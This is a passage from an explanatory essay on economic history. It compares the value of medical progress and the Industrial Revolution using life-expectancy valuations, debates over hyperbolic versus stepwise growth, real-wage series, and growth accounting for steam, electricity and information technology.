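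Brynjolfsson wants statisticians to publish, alongside GDP, a measure that includes consumer surplus. Counting Facebook's benefits to its users could add as much as 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth, according to Bloomberg's *Give Up Facebook for a Month and Help Economists Fix GDP*. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Krugman (2025) asked him whether GDP had also missed the enormous improvements in public health in the early twentieth century. Brynjolfsson agreed that it had, and said that nobody had done a good job of measuring the consumer surplus from smallpox vaccines. Counting the missing value for the Internet alone would therefore raise its ranking among technological changes only because economists had measured it first.

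## How much was modern medicine worth?

GDP includes the price of a vaccine but not the extra years the vaccinated person lives, so it misses most of what medicine does for people. Demographers measure those years through life expectancy. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 79 in 2024, the highest on record according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Over roughly the same period, global life expectancy rose from about 32 years to about 73, which is about 26 years higher than the American figure in 1900.

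The early figures are rough because most countries kept no usable death records in 1900. Even the American tables for that time covered only ten states and the District of Columbia, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). Life expectancy is the average number of years that an imaginary group of 100,000 babies would live if the death rates at each age in a single year never changed. It is not a forecast, and babies born in 2024 will live longer than 79 years on average if health keeps improving.

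### Infants and adults

*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) reports that nearly 18 percent of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday. At 2024 death rates, 0.6 percent of boys would die that early, and it would take until about age 63 for 18 percent to die.

Deaths in infancy greatly reduce average life expectancy. If 18 of every 100 boys die almost at once and the other 82 live to an average age of 56, life expectancy at birth is 46, about what it was for American boys in 1900. Saving nearly all of those infants, with no other change, would have raised it to almost 56, providing about 10 of the 30 years that men have gained since. Saving the same share of infants today would add about 13 years, because each could now expect to reach 77. Lower infant mortality therefore accounts for between about a third and a little under half of the gain, depending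 on whether it is counted before or after improvements at older ages.

The rest came from older children and adults living longer. A 30-year-old man could expect to live another 34.9 years in 1900 and 46.2 in 2000. Until the middle of the century, progress was mostly among the young, and life expectancy at 50 barely changed. Between 1950 and 2000, men's life expectancy at birth rose by another 9.1 years, including 2.1 from lower infant mortality and 3.7 from fewer deaths from heart disease. The figures for women were similar.

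### From small risks to the price of a year

To compare added years with added income, economists need a price for a year of life. They usually start from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Murphy and Topel give the example of workers who want an extra $500 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, one more would die each year and the extra pay would total $5 million, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure is based on small risks, and most of the workers would presumably refuse any sum to accept certain death.

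The extra wage measures willingness to accept, like the payments people wanted for leaving Facebook, but with the advantage that workers really take the jobs. Other studies use the prices of products that reduce the risk of a fatal injury. One survey of this research suggested a range of $5.5 million to $7.5 million in 2004 dollars, and Murphy and Topel used $6.3 million, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency was then applying to its regulations. The wage evidence is weaker where workers don't know the risks or have nowhere else to work. A miner who doesn't know the dust is dangerous won't ask for extra pay to breathe it, so an estimate based on his wage would wrongly imply that he puts no value on his life. People who choose dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do.

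To convert the value of a life into the value of a year, suppose that a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years and that her remaining life is worth $6.3 million. Economists discount benefits that arrive later, and at 3.5 percent a year, 40 years of life are worth only about 21.4 times as much as one year now. Each year is therefore worth about $295,000 when she lives it, rather than the $157,500 she would get by dividing $6.3 million by 40. A drug that lets her live to 90 instead of 80 adds ten years, but they are so far off that they are worth only as much as 2.1 years now, or about $620,000. If the drug instead saved her from dying at 40 and gave her ten years immediately, those years would be worth about $2.5 million.

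Murphy and Topel let the value of a year of life vary with age. They count free time as well as income, then add consumer surplus. They use the example of a 50-year-old man who earns $30 an hour and has 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and leisure. Those hours are worth $120,000 at his wage, and the surplus adds about $253,000, for a total of about $373,000. The value of a year is highest at around 50 and falls by more than half by 80.

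The surplus depends partly on how far a person's consumption could fall before life was no longer worth living. Murphy and Topel assume it could fall to 10 percent of its current level, and say they know of no formal evidence on the question. Varying this and one other assumption within the ranges they consider gives values for the man's year from $169,000 to $731,000. Some earlier studies of new drugs and heart disease valued a year of life at $25,000, and at that figure the same medical progress would be valued at about a fifteenth as much.

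### Health compared with everything else people consume

On these assumptions, the rise in life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million to an average American alive in 2000. A newborn gained years with a present value of nearly $2 million, and a man between 20 and 40 gained about $1 million. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Life* quotes Topel as suggesting that anyone who finds this implausible imagine being offered $1.2 million to accept the health of an average American in 1900. Anyone who would want more may think the estimate too low. But asking what people would pay for those years might produce a much smaller number, as it did with Facebook. The estimate also values decades of life at a price inferred from people's choices about tiny risks, and nobody has observed their choices when decades are at stake.

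In *The Health of Nations* (2003), the economist William Nordhaus had posed a similar choice between keeping the improvements in health since 1950 and keeping the improvements in everything else people consume. He estimated that the two were worth roughly the same, and reached a similar conclusion for the whole twentieth century. Everything else includes cars, electric appliances, air travel and television. If medicine had produced all of the gain in health, it would be worth about as much as every other technology of the century combined, at least in the United States.

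Murphy and Topel value the fall in American mortality between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, or $3.2 trillion a year, about half of GDP. The growth in health spending over the same years had a present value of about $35 trillion, leaving a net gain of about $61 trillion, most of it from the 1970s. In the 1990s, the extra spending on women's care exceeded the value of the years they gained at every age except among newborns. People who smoked less also gave up something they enjoyed, which offsets part of the gain in health. Murphy and Topel estimate that if all the improvement among middle-aged men had come from learning that smoking was harmful, the net gain would be about half the gross gain.

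These sums leave out the ways medicine improves lives without lengthening them, as a hip replacement may do. Murphy and Topel roughly estimate that better quality of life since 1970 was worth about twice as much as the added years. They noticed that a 55-year-old man in 2000 had the same chance of dying as a 49-year-old in 1970, and assumed that he also had the younger man's quality of life. That is a large assumption, because a pill that prevents heart attacks lowers the risk of death but doesn't help a bad knee.

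### McKeown and the years before antibiotics

Americans had already gained more than ten years of life expectancy by 1937, when the first widely effective drugs against bacterial infections came into use. Swedish records go back further, and Murphy and Topel note that life expectancy in Sweden rose by 15 years over the nineteenth century. Doctors at that time could vaccinate against smallpox but could cure very little.

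The British physician Thomas McKeown based a famous argument on this timing. In *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976), he showed that deaths from tuberculosis and several other infections in England and Wales had fallen steeply long before doctors had an effective drug or vaccine. He also doubted that the germs had become less dangerous or that sanitation could explain much of the fall in airborne diseases. He therefore credited rising living standards, above all better food, which helps people survive infections.

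McKeown's dates are strong evidence against giving most of the credit to drugs, but much weaker evidence for nutrition, which he arrived at mainly by ruling out the alternatives. The historian Simon Szreter objected in 1988 that McKeown had underrated local governments' work in building sewers and cleaning up the water supply. If Szreter was right, the credit still doesn't go to doctors treating patients, but it may go to medicine if that includes public health.

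### Clean water

Cities began cleaning their water in different years, so economists can compare them just as they can compare towns that got television early or late. In 2005, Cutler and Miller did this for large American cities in the early twentieth century. They credited filtration and chlorination with 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. For some years this was the leading evidence that public health, rather than food or wages, had caused the decline.

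The economists Anderson, Charles and Rees later found that Cutler and Miller had wrongly transcribed 79 of their 410 counts of infant deaths. Correcting these and other errors cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. Their own study, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), also covered sewage treatment and bacteriological standards for milk. Filtration was associated with an 11 to 12 percent reduction in infant mortality, and none of the other measures appeared to have contributed. An earlier version, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, had concluded that no measure contributed substantially.

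A 12 percent reduction in infant mortality can account for more than 12 percent of the total decline. Suppose infant mortality in a city fell from 150 deaths per thousand births to 50, and filtration removed 12 percent of the original 150. Filtration would then have prevented 18 deaths per thousand births, or 18 percent of the decline, which is still far below three-quarters.

In a published comment on the new study, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected what they called "unambiguous data mistakes" and accepted that the effect on infants was smaller than they had first reported. But they still attributed 38 percent of the fall in total mortality to clean water. The disagreement has therefore narrowed about infants but not about total mortality, and the 2005 figure of three-quarters for infants should no longer be used.

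Households that already boiled their drinking water had less to gain from a filtration plant. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* raises the possibility that Black families were less likely to be able to afford to boil or disinfect their water. It cites earlier research by Werner Troesken, who found that bacteria in city water were more closely associated with deaths from waterborne disease among Black residents than among white ones.

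If clean water did not cause most of the fall in mortality, better living conditions and nutrition may have. Anderson and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it "an educated guess", and like McKeown they reach it largely by elimination. Medical advice may also have helped. Once doctors knew that germs caused disease, they could tell parents everywhere to wash their hands and boil the baby's milk. If parents in every city took this advice at about the same time, comparing cities would miss its effect, just as comparing counties misses television's effects on national politics. Medicine would then deserve some credit for what seems to be an improvement in living conditions.

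### Drugs and vaccines

Sulfa drugs give a clearer test of medicine in the narrow sense. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, compared deaths from diseases the drugs could treat with deaths from diseases they could not. The drugs reached American patients in 1937, and by 1943 they had reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. Life expectancy rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 years as a result, because most Americans died of other causes.

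That is a lot for one family of drugs in six years, and penicillin soon added more. But it is small compared with the 21 years or so of life expectancy that Americans gained between 1900 and 1950. Treatment probably accounts for only a few of those years. It accounts for a larger share of the 9 years gained between 1950 and 2000, when deaths from heart disease fell, though a decline in smoking also helped reduce those deaths. Some gains have little to do with either treatment or smoking. According to Arias and colleagues, fewer deaths from accidental injuries, a category that includes most drug overdoses, made up 45 percent of the improvements behind the latest rise in life expectancy, compared with 9 percent for heart disease and 6.5 percent for cancer.

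The case for medicine is stronger in poorer countries, which got vaccines and antibiotics while many of their children were still dying of infections. Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet*, estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccine alone accounted for about 94 million, and vaccination explained about 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period. These estimates come from comparing the real world with a modelled one in which nobody was vaccinated but everything else was the same. Without a measles vaccine, governments might have spent more on treating measles, so the true difference could be smaller, but no plausible substitute would have saved most of those children.

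### Whose years count for more

By the same estimate, the vaccines saved 10.2 billion years of healthy life, mostly in countries where people earn far less than Americans. This affects any ranking in money, because the value of a statistical life rises with income. Someone who earns $3,000 a year cannot give up $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death as easily as someone who earns $60,000.

The same thing happens across time. When Murphy and Topel value progress at the date it occurred, they scale the price of a year of life to average income in that decade, so a year in the 1900s counts for less than a fifth of a year in the 1990s. This affects the comparison between the two halves of the century, as adding up their decade averages shows.

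| Period | Years added to American life expectancy | Value per person when the gain occurred (2004 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | about 21 | about $316,000 |
| 1950–2000 | about 9 | about $357,000 |

The gains in the second half of the century were worth more, although the first half added more than twice as many years of life. If every year is priced at its value in 2000, the first half's gains are worth more, and more than 80 percent of a newborn's gain had come by 1950. If anything, the table adjusts too little for income. In Murphy and Topel's model, a 10 percent rise in income should raise the value of a year by more than 13 percent, which would make the early gains look even smaller.

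The ranking of two treatments can reverse in a similar way. Suppose a heart drug gives Americans a million extra years of life, valued at $300,000 each, and a vaccine gives ten million, valued at $15,000 each, to children in a country with a twentieth of the income. At these values, the drug is worth $300 billion and the vaccine $150 billion. If every year counts equally, the vaccine is ten times as important as the drug.

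Local values make sense for some decisions. If a poor country's government has to choose between safer roads and more schools, and its own citizens pay for both, valuing their safety at the American rate could lead it to spend money on roads that they would rather have spent on schools. But ranking historical changes doesn't involve spending anyone's money, so it is hard to see why a year of a child's life in Malawi should count for a twentieth as much as one in Ohio.

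Counting years equally involves a judgement too, since it treats a year at 85 in poor health like a year at 20. It also strongly favours medicine. In a country where the average income is $3,000, one added year valued at $300,000 is worth a century of income, so almost any vaccine would outrank almost any improvement in material living standards. At local prices the same year would be worth about five years of income, and a long period of economic growth could be worth a comparable amount.

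## How large a change was the Industrial Revolution?

The longest period of economic growth on record began with the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date in Britain from about 1760 to 1830. The revolution affected income, health and military power, among other things, so counting only hours or years of life would miss most of its effects. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) charts six measures of well-being and power from 1000 BC to 2000. All six stay nearly flat for about 2,800 years and turn sharply upward soon after 1800.

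| Measure | Source of the figures | Before about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Historians' estimates, then national records | Muehlhauser's own line, rising slowly from 25 to 30 years |
| Income per person | Estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong | Roughly $90 to $200 a year, in 1990 dollars |
| Share of people above extreme poverty ($1 a day) | World Bank figures, and historical estimates back to 1820 | Muehlhauser's own line, low and rising slowly |
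| Energy captured per person, including food and fuel | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris | A slow rise, for the leading regions of East and West only |
| War-making capacity | Morris again | Under 0.2 points before 1600, against 250 for the West in 2000 |
| Share of people in democracies | Polity IV, a data set that starts in 1800 | Zero, by assumption |

War-making capacity is a proxy for technology in general. Morris scored each society on the number of fighters it could field, the range and force of their weapons, and how quickly it could move and supply them. Muehlhauser defends this seemingly odd measure of well-being by reasoning that a society able to drop bombs on the other side of the world within hours can also send people and goods there.

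The early curves look flat partly because they rest on guesses. Nobody has world figures for life expectancy or poverty before the nineteenth century, so Muehlhauser drew smooth lines through the range that historians think likely. Smooth lines can't show the Black Death, which must have cut life expectancy sharply for a few years. The early income figures are not much firmer. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), DeLong derived them from population estimates by assuming that income per person stayed roughly constant. The six measures also overlap, since richer societies have less poverty and use more energy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measures would be.

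Even so, the errors would have to be enormous to remove the bend. Every regional estimate of ancient or medieval life expectancy that Muehlhauser found was below 45 years, and the world average reached about 66 in 2000. On his figures, world life expectancy moved by at most about 5 years before industrialisation and rose by about 36 afterwards. By comparison, a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy. But the 36 years include all the gains from medicine and clean water, and Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the rise. He finds that plausible but is unsure whether it is probable.

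He also wanted to chart happiness and the quality of people's social lives, but researchers have measured these only recently. People who live today in conditions like those before 1800 tend to report low satisfaction with their lives, which suggests a large gain since then. But people adapt to their circumstances, and those who lived before 1800 may have done so too. He would have preferred to measure political freedom by the share of people who were not enslaved, though its trend might not have changed around 1800. He collected regional estimates and gave up, partly because slavery declined in northern Europe during the Middle Ages while it may have grown in the Islamic world.

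No other recorded event changed Muehlhauser's measures nearly as much as the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7 percent of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5 percent, but the population recovered, typically within a few decades, and none of the long-run trends changed direction. The Second World War appears as a small kink in the rising population curve. The agricultural revolution is the strongest other candidate, but it happened before written records, and he had too little data to include it.

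### What small growth rates do over two centuries

Because growth compounds, the small difference between 1 percent and 2 percent growth leads to a very large difference in income over two centuries. The table starts from an income of $1,000.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Income after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 693 years | $1,221 |
| 1 percent | 70 years | $7,316 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | $52,485 |

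Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. The table also shows why income before 1800 must have grown by far less than 0.1 percent a year on average. Even that rate would have multiplied income by six between the year 1 and 1800, but DeLong's estimates from ancient times to 1800 vary by little more than a factor of two.

DeLong's figures rise from about $200 in 1800 to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Growth was about 0.8 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6 percent in the second half and 2.3 percent in the twentieth century. More than nine-tenths of the gain in dollars came after 1900, long after the Industrial Revolution had ended in Britain. The Industrial Revolution therefore counts as the largest change in recorded history only if it is treated as a growth effect and credited with growth that continued for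 a century and a half after it ended.

The lines in Muehlhauser's chart still bent when one of his readers replotted them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. The bend is therefore more than an effect of the ordinary scale. On that scale, anything growing at a steady percentage rate looks flat and then steep, because 2 percent of a large number is more than 2 percent of a small one.

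### Slow growth in Britain

British economic growth was slow early in the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, argued that new technology transformed only a few industries before about 1830 and added little to national income. Their figures imply very slow growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. According to *Factor Prices*, it grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 0.35 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. The standard figures from the 1960s had implied 1.3 percent a year for 1800 to 1830.

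Much of the revision came from weighting each industry correctly. British cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7 percent a year, but cotton was a small part of industry. One older index in effect gave it a weight of 12 percent, when 6 percent was closer to the truth. If everything else grew at 1 percent a year, industry as a whole grew at 1.7 percent with the larger weight and 1.4 percent with the smaller. Harley pointed out in 1982 that cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. Older textile trades, such as wool and linen, and the processing of farm products into food, drink and leather together generated more income than those three.

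The economist Peter Temin objected that Britain also exported pottery, soap, silverware and many other manufactured goods. If only cotton and iron had improved, he argued, Britain should have specialised in those and bought the rest abroad. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of trade in which a crowded country with limited farmland exports many kinds of manufactured goods anyway. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that small workshops kept few records and that the statistics miss improvements in quality. This is probably true to some extent, but nobody can say how much correcting for it would add to estimated growth.

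Newer annual figures have not changed the picture much. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820. It grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year over the sixty years to 1830, and at that rate income takes more than 170 years to double. In 1820, the Industrial Revolution would have looked like a modest improvement. This rules out the idea that Britain was transformed within a generation, but it barely reduces the size of the change by 2000, because a rise in the growth rate always has a small effect at first.

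### Progress that fed more people

Another objection is that income per person understates how much changed before 1800. The economist Steven Landsburg wrote that for the first 99,800 years or so of modern human history "nothing happened" to most people's standard of living. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, calls this a mistake that comes from looking only at income per person. He quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who likewise argues that people's capabilities grew steadily and the gains went into a larger population.

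Thomas Malthus described the mechanism at the end of the eighteenth century. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people just well enough for births to equal deaths, and a better plough raises the harvest by 20 percent. People eat better, more children survive and the population grows. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. The population keeps growing until income per person has fallen back to its original level, where births equal deaths again. The valley then feeds perhaps 1,440 people.

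The figure of 1,440 comes from DeLong's rule of thumb for measuring technology, which multiplies average income by the square root of population. Under this rule, a society that supports four times as many people at the same income counts as twice as capable. A 20 percent improvement in technology therefore lets the valley support 1.44 times as many people (1.2 × 1.2). DeLong does not insist on the square root and calls his results only guesses. But some rule of this kind is necessary because income per person gives no weight to the 440 additional people. Whether their lives make the change larger is partly a moral question.

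On DeLong's index, technology improved more than sevenfold between 8000 BC and 1500, and 27-fold between 1870 and 2024. Growth in the index rose from about 0.33 percent a year in the century before 1870 (he gives 0.45 elsewhere) to at least 2.1 percent a year afterward. The index was designed to give earlier people credit for their progress, but it still bends sharply at 1870, seventy years later than the bend in Muehlhauser's charts.

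Total world output grew by a larger factor in the twelve millennia before 1820 than in the two centuries since. The estimates used in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) start in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion, from 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Output reached $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, so it grew about 460-fold in the first period and about 100-fold in the second. Industrialisation looks far larger when measured by income per person or by the rate of change.

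The Malthusian mechanism also makes Britain's slow start look more impressive. Its population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, while earlier experience suggested that growth above about 0.5 percent would lower wages. Crafts estimates that the extra people would once have reduced real wages by about 25 percent. Instead, wages rose by 11.6 percent, making them almost 50 percent higher than they would have been under the old pattern. This comparison may give the Industrial Revolution too much credit, because if industrial jobs encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, it caused some of the population pressure that it relieved.

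### A break or a long acceleration

Economists also disagree about whether world growth changed suddenly around 1800 or had been speeding up for thousands of years. If it was already speeding up, the Industrial Revolution deserves less credit, because something similar would probably have happened before long without it.

The doubling times of world output look like a long acceleration. Starting from the year 0, *Hyperbolic growth* gives them as roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The third doubling ended in 1765, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun. A plausible cause of the acceleration is that a larger population has more people to think of new ideas, and better ideas can support a larger population. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) includes a self-described "very crude" analysis that plots output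 against doubling time and puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend.

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built a statistical model of this acceleration. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, instead of staying constant as in ordinary exponential growth, and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. As he explains in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power of about 0.55, so it slightly more than doubles each time output quadruples.

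With growth of this kind, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Roodman's model reaches infinite output in about 2047, which he regards as impossible, so the pattern has to fail at some point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has halved since.

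To test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break from earlier growth, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from there. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. He repeated the test for later dates, each time fitting the model to data up to the previous date, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. One such result could be chance, but three in a row suggest that the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern. Growth since 1990, by contrast, has been slower than the model predicts.

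Hanson proposed that history consists of a few separate growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He fitted three of them to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. His model gives doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. It also allows transitions between modes to be sudden or gradual. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because both needed the same land. Industry took over slowly, and Hanson suggests that this is because farming and industry were complementary, with better farming freeing workers for industry.

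The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple accelerating curve. But it has eight adjustable numbers, more than the simple curve, and extra numbers improve the fit to past data whether or not the theory is right. A 6.3-year doubling time would also mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, he explained that the change to industry was still only half complete. At that time output was doubling about every nineteen years, with no sign of the acceleration his model implied.

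All of this depends on the early data, which Garfinkel doubts can support any such conclusion. In a well-known 1993 paper, Michael Kremer found that population growth had accelerated since prehistory. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating for millennia before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

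A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 could account for all of an apparent acceleration in growth between then and 1500. Suppose the world had 450 million people in 1500. If it had 200 million in the year 1, its population grew by 0.054 percent a year, but if it had 300 million, the rate was exactly half that, 0.027 percent.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had read an earlier draft, accepted in a reply that these figures were too unreliable to use. But he pointed out that growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, where the data are better. A theory of constant growth within each era fits that period badly. He also thought gradual acceleration was the simpler starting assumption. Roodman mostly agreed, though he called it "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes. The better data show that growth sped up a great deal between 1500 and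 1900, and that nineteenth-century growth was fast even for an accelerating economy, but they can't show whether the acceleration began in 1500 or with the start of farming.

### Who paid for the transition

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the century. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. An earlier version, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, put the rise in output per worker between 1800 and 1840 at 37 percent. Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and that capitalists then invested those profits in further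 growth.

Crafts accepts that living standards rose slowly but disputes how income was divided between workers and employers. His argument depends on the difference between what a wage buys and what it costs the employer. If the price of cloth falls by a fifth while the price of bread stays the same, a weaver on the same money wage can buy no more bread than before, but the mill owner has to sell a quarter more cloth to pay him. The weaver's living standard has barely improved, yet his wage has not fallen as a share of the mill's earnings.

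Crafts compares wages with the prices of everything Britain produced, and finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but in Crafts's figures the increase came out of landowners' share. Some of the benefit also went to foreign customers, who got cheaper cotton as the price of British exports fell by more than 40 percent relative to imports between 1801 and 1840.

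The size of the pause in wage growth depends on which wage series is right. Output per worker rose by about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840. Over the same years, real wages rose by 12 percent in the most widely accepted series and by 18 percent in Allen's. Two more recent series show increases of 35 and 46.5 percent, which would mean hardly any pause, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. Even on his own account, what the average worker could buy grew by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1770 and 1820.

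The first farmers may have been worse off than hunters. Roodman writes that through most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, while living standards hardly improved and "may even have declined". A decline is possible under the Malthusian mechanism because income settles at the level where births equal deaths. If settled families could raise more children than families who moved camp, a farming population would have kept growing until each person had less than a hunter did.

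Height would be a good test of living standards, since children who are badly fed or often ill grow up shorter. A reader commenting on DeLong's essay says that farming reduced average height by two inches, but gives no source. If farming lowered living standards, the loss may have lasted thousands of years. In Britain, by contrast, wages had nearly caught up with output by 1850, according to Crafts's figures.

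## How much of a change can be credited to one technology?

The Industrial Revolution combined steam engines, cotton machinery, better farming and new ways of moving goods, so its total size does not show how much any one of them mattered. Economists divide up the credit with growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the contributions of labour, capital and productivity, or of particular industries. To find how much an industry's own improvement adds to national productivity, they multiply two numbers:

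*industry's contribution = its productivity growth × its share of national output*

Rapid improvement in a tiny industry can therefore matter less than slow improvement in a large one. From 1996 to 1999, American computer manufacturing produced 1.6 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming, and its productivity grew by 16.6 percent a year, according to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000). Multiplying those averages gives a contribution of about 0.27 percentage points a year to productivity growth across those businesses. Oliner and Sichel published 0.26 because they multiplied year by year. An early draft had 16.3 percent growth and a 1.3 percent share, which gave 0.22, so nearly all of the revision came from the share.

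The British cotton industry had an effect similar in size to that of American computer making, though its productivity grew much more slowly. *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution* (Clark 2002) applies the formula to estimates by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. Cotton's productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and its output averaged 7 percent of GDP, so it added 0.18 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth. That was almost a third of all British productivity growth, while computer making supplied a little under a quarter of the American total.

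The American productivity figures are estimated from prices. If computers get 16 percent cheaper relative to other goods while manufacturers pay as much as before for labour and parts, the manufacturers must be using fewer resources per computer or losing money. Weak demand could also push prices down, but it should have reduced profit margins too. Oliner and Sichel checked this in the accounts of Intel, the largest chip maker, whose profit margin rose from 20 percent in the early 1990s to 25 percent later in the decade. This evidence comes from only one company, and they call it "far from definitive".

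### Making computers and using them

Businesses that buy computers also produce more. Economists estimate how much this adds to economic growth by multiplying the growth of the computer stock by the share of national income that computers earn. Nobody observes that income directly, so Oliner and Sichel worked out what a computer would have to earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 34 percent of its value to falling prices and another 30 percent to depreciation, and its owner needed a further 4 percent to match the return on other investments, so it had to earn about 68 percent of its value in a year.

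This assumes that companies invest sensibly. A company that bought a thousand computers and never used them would still appear to have gained from them. Michael Kiley, then also at the Federal Reserve, allowed for the disruption of installing new machines and concluded that computer hardware had reduced American growth by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998. His colleague Karl Whelan, who made no such allowance, found that it had added 0.82 points a year between 1996 and 1998.

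On Oliner and Sichel's assumptions, information technology explains most of the recovery in American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.04 percentage points between the first and second halves of the decade. In June 2000, Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.45 points of this to greater use of information technology and 0.26 to more efficient production of computers, including the chips inside them. Together these explain about two-thirds of the recovery. The San Francisco Fed (2001), drawing on the same study, credits the production of information technology with 0.37 points, which raises the total to nearly four-fifths. The totals differ mainly because the Fed also counts chips that went into other products.

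### Steam, electricity and information technology

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts used the same kind of accounts to compare information technology with two earlier general purpose technologies. His figures combine the gains from making each technology with the gains from using it, and count railways as part of steam.

| Technology | Period | Points added to growth per year | Share of growth in output per person |
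|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4 percent |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 2 percent |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24 percent |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28 percent |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 | 47 percent |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30 percent |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55 percent |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56 percent |

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) extends the steam series to 1910. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, well below information technology's contribution in the 1970s and 1980s. In the table, electricity contributed most in the 1920s and information technology in the late 1990s. Information technology's contribution fell after 2000.

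Part of the gap between steam and computers comes from the way statisticians measure them. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so they count a machine with twice the power at the same price as a large price cut. Nobody has made this adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimates that it added almost 0.2 points a year to the figures for information technology before 1995.

The figures for steam also leave out spillovers, the gains a technology brings to an industry beyond what the equipment's owners earn from it. As an upper limit, Crafts credits steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron, or 0.22 points a year. This overstates steam's contribution, because inventors originally developed the famous textile machines for other kinds of power. With both corrections, steam rises to 0.48 points in 1830–1860 and information technology falls to about 0.5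 in 1974–1990. Their ranking before 1990 is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, although information technology was far ahead by the late 1990s.

These figures are also annual rates, which measure speed as much as size. Crafts's figures for steam add up to about 21 points of growth over the 150 years to 1910. Information technology added about 25 points over the 27 years to 2000, or about 20 if the quality adjustment is removed throughout. By this count the two had contributed similar amounts, but steam took more than five times as long. Computers have continued to add to growth since 2000.

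### Why steam added little before 1830

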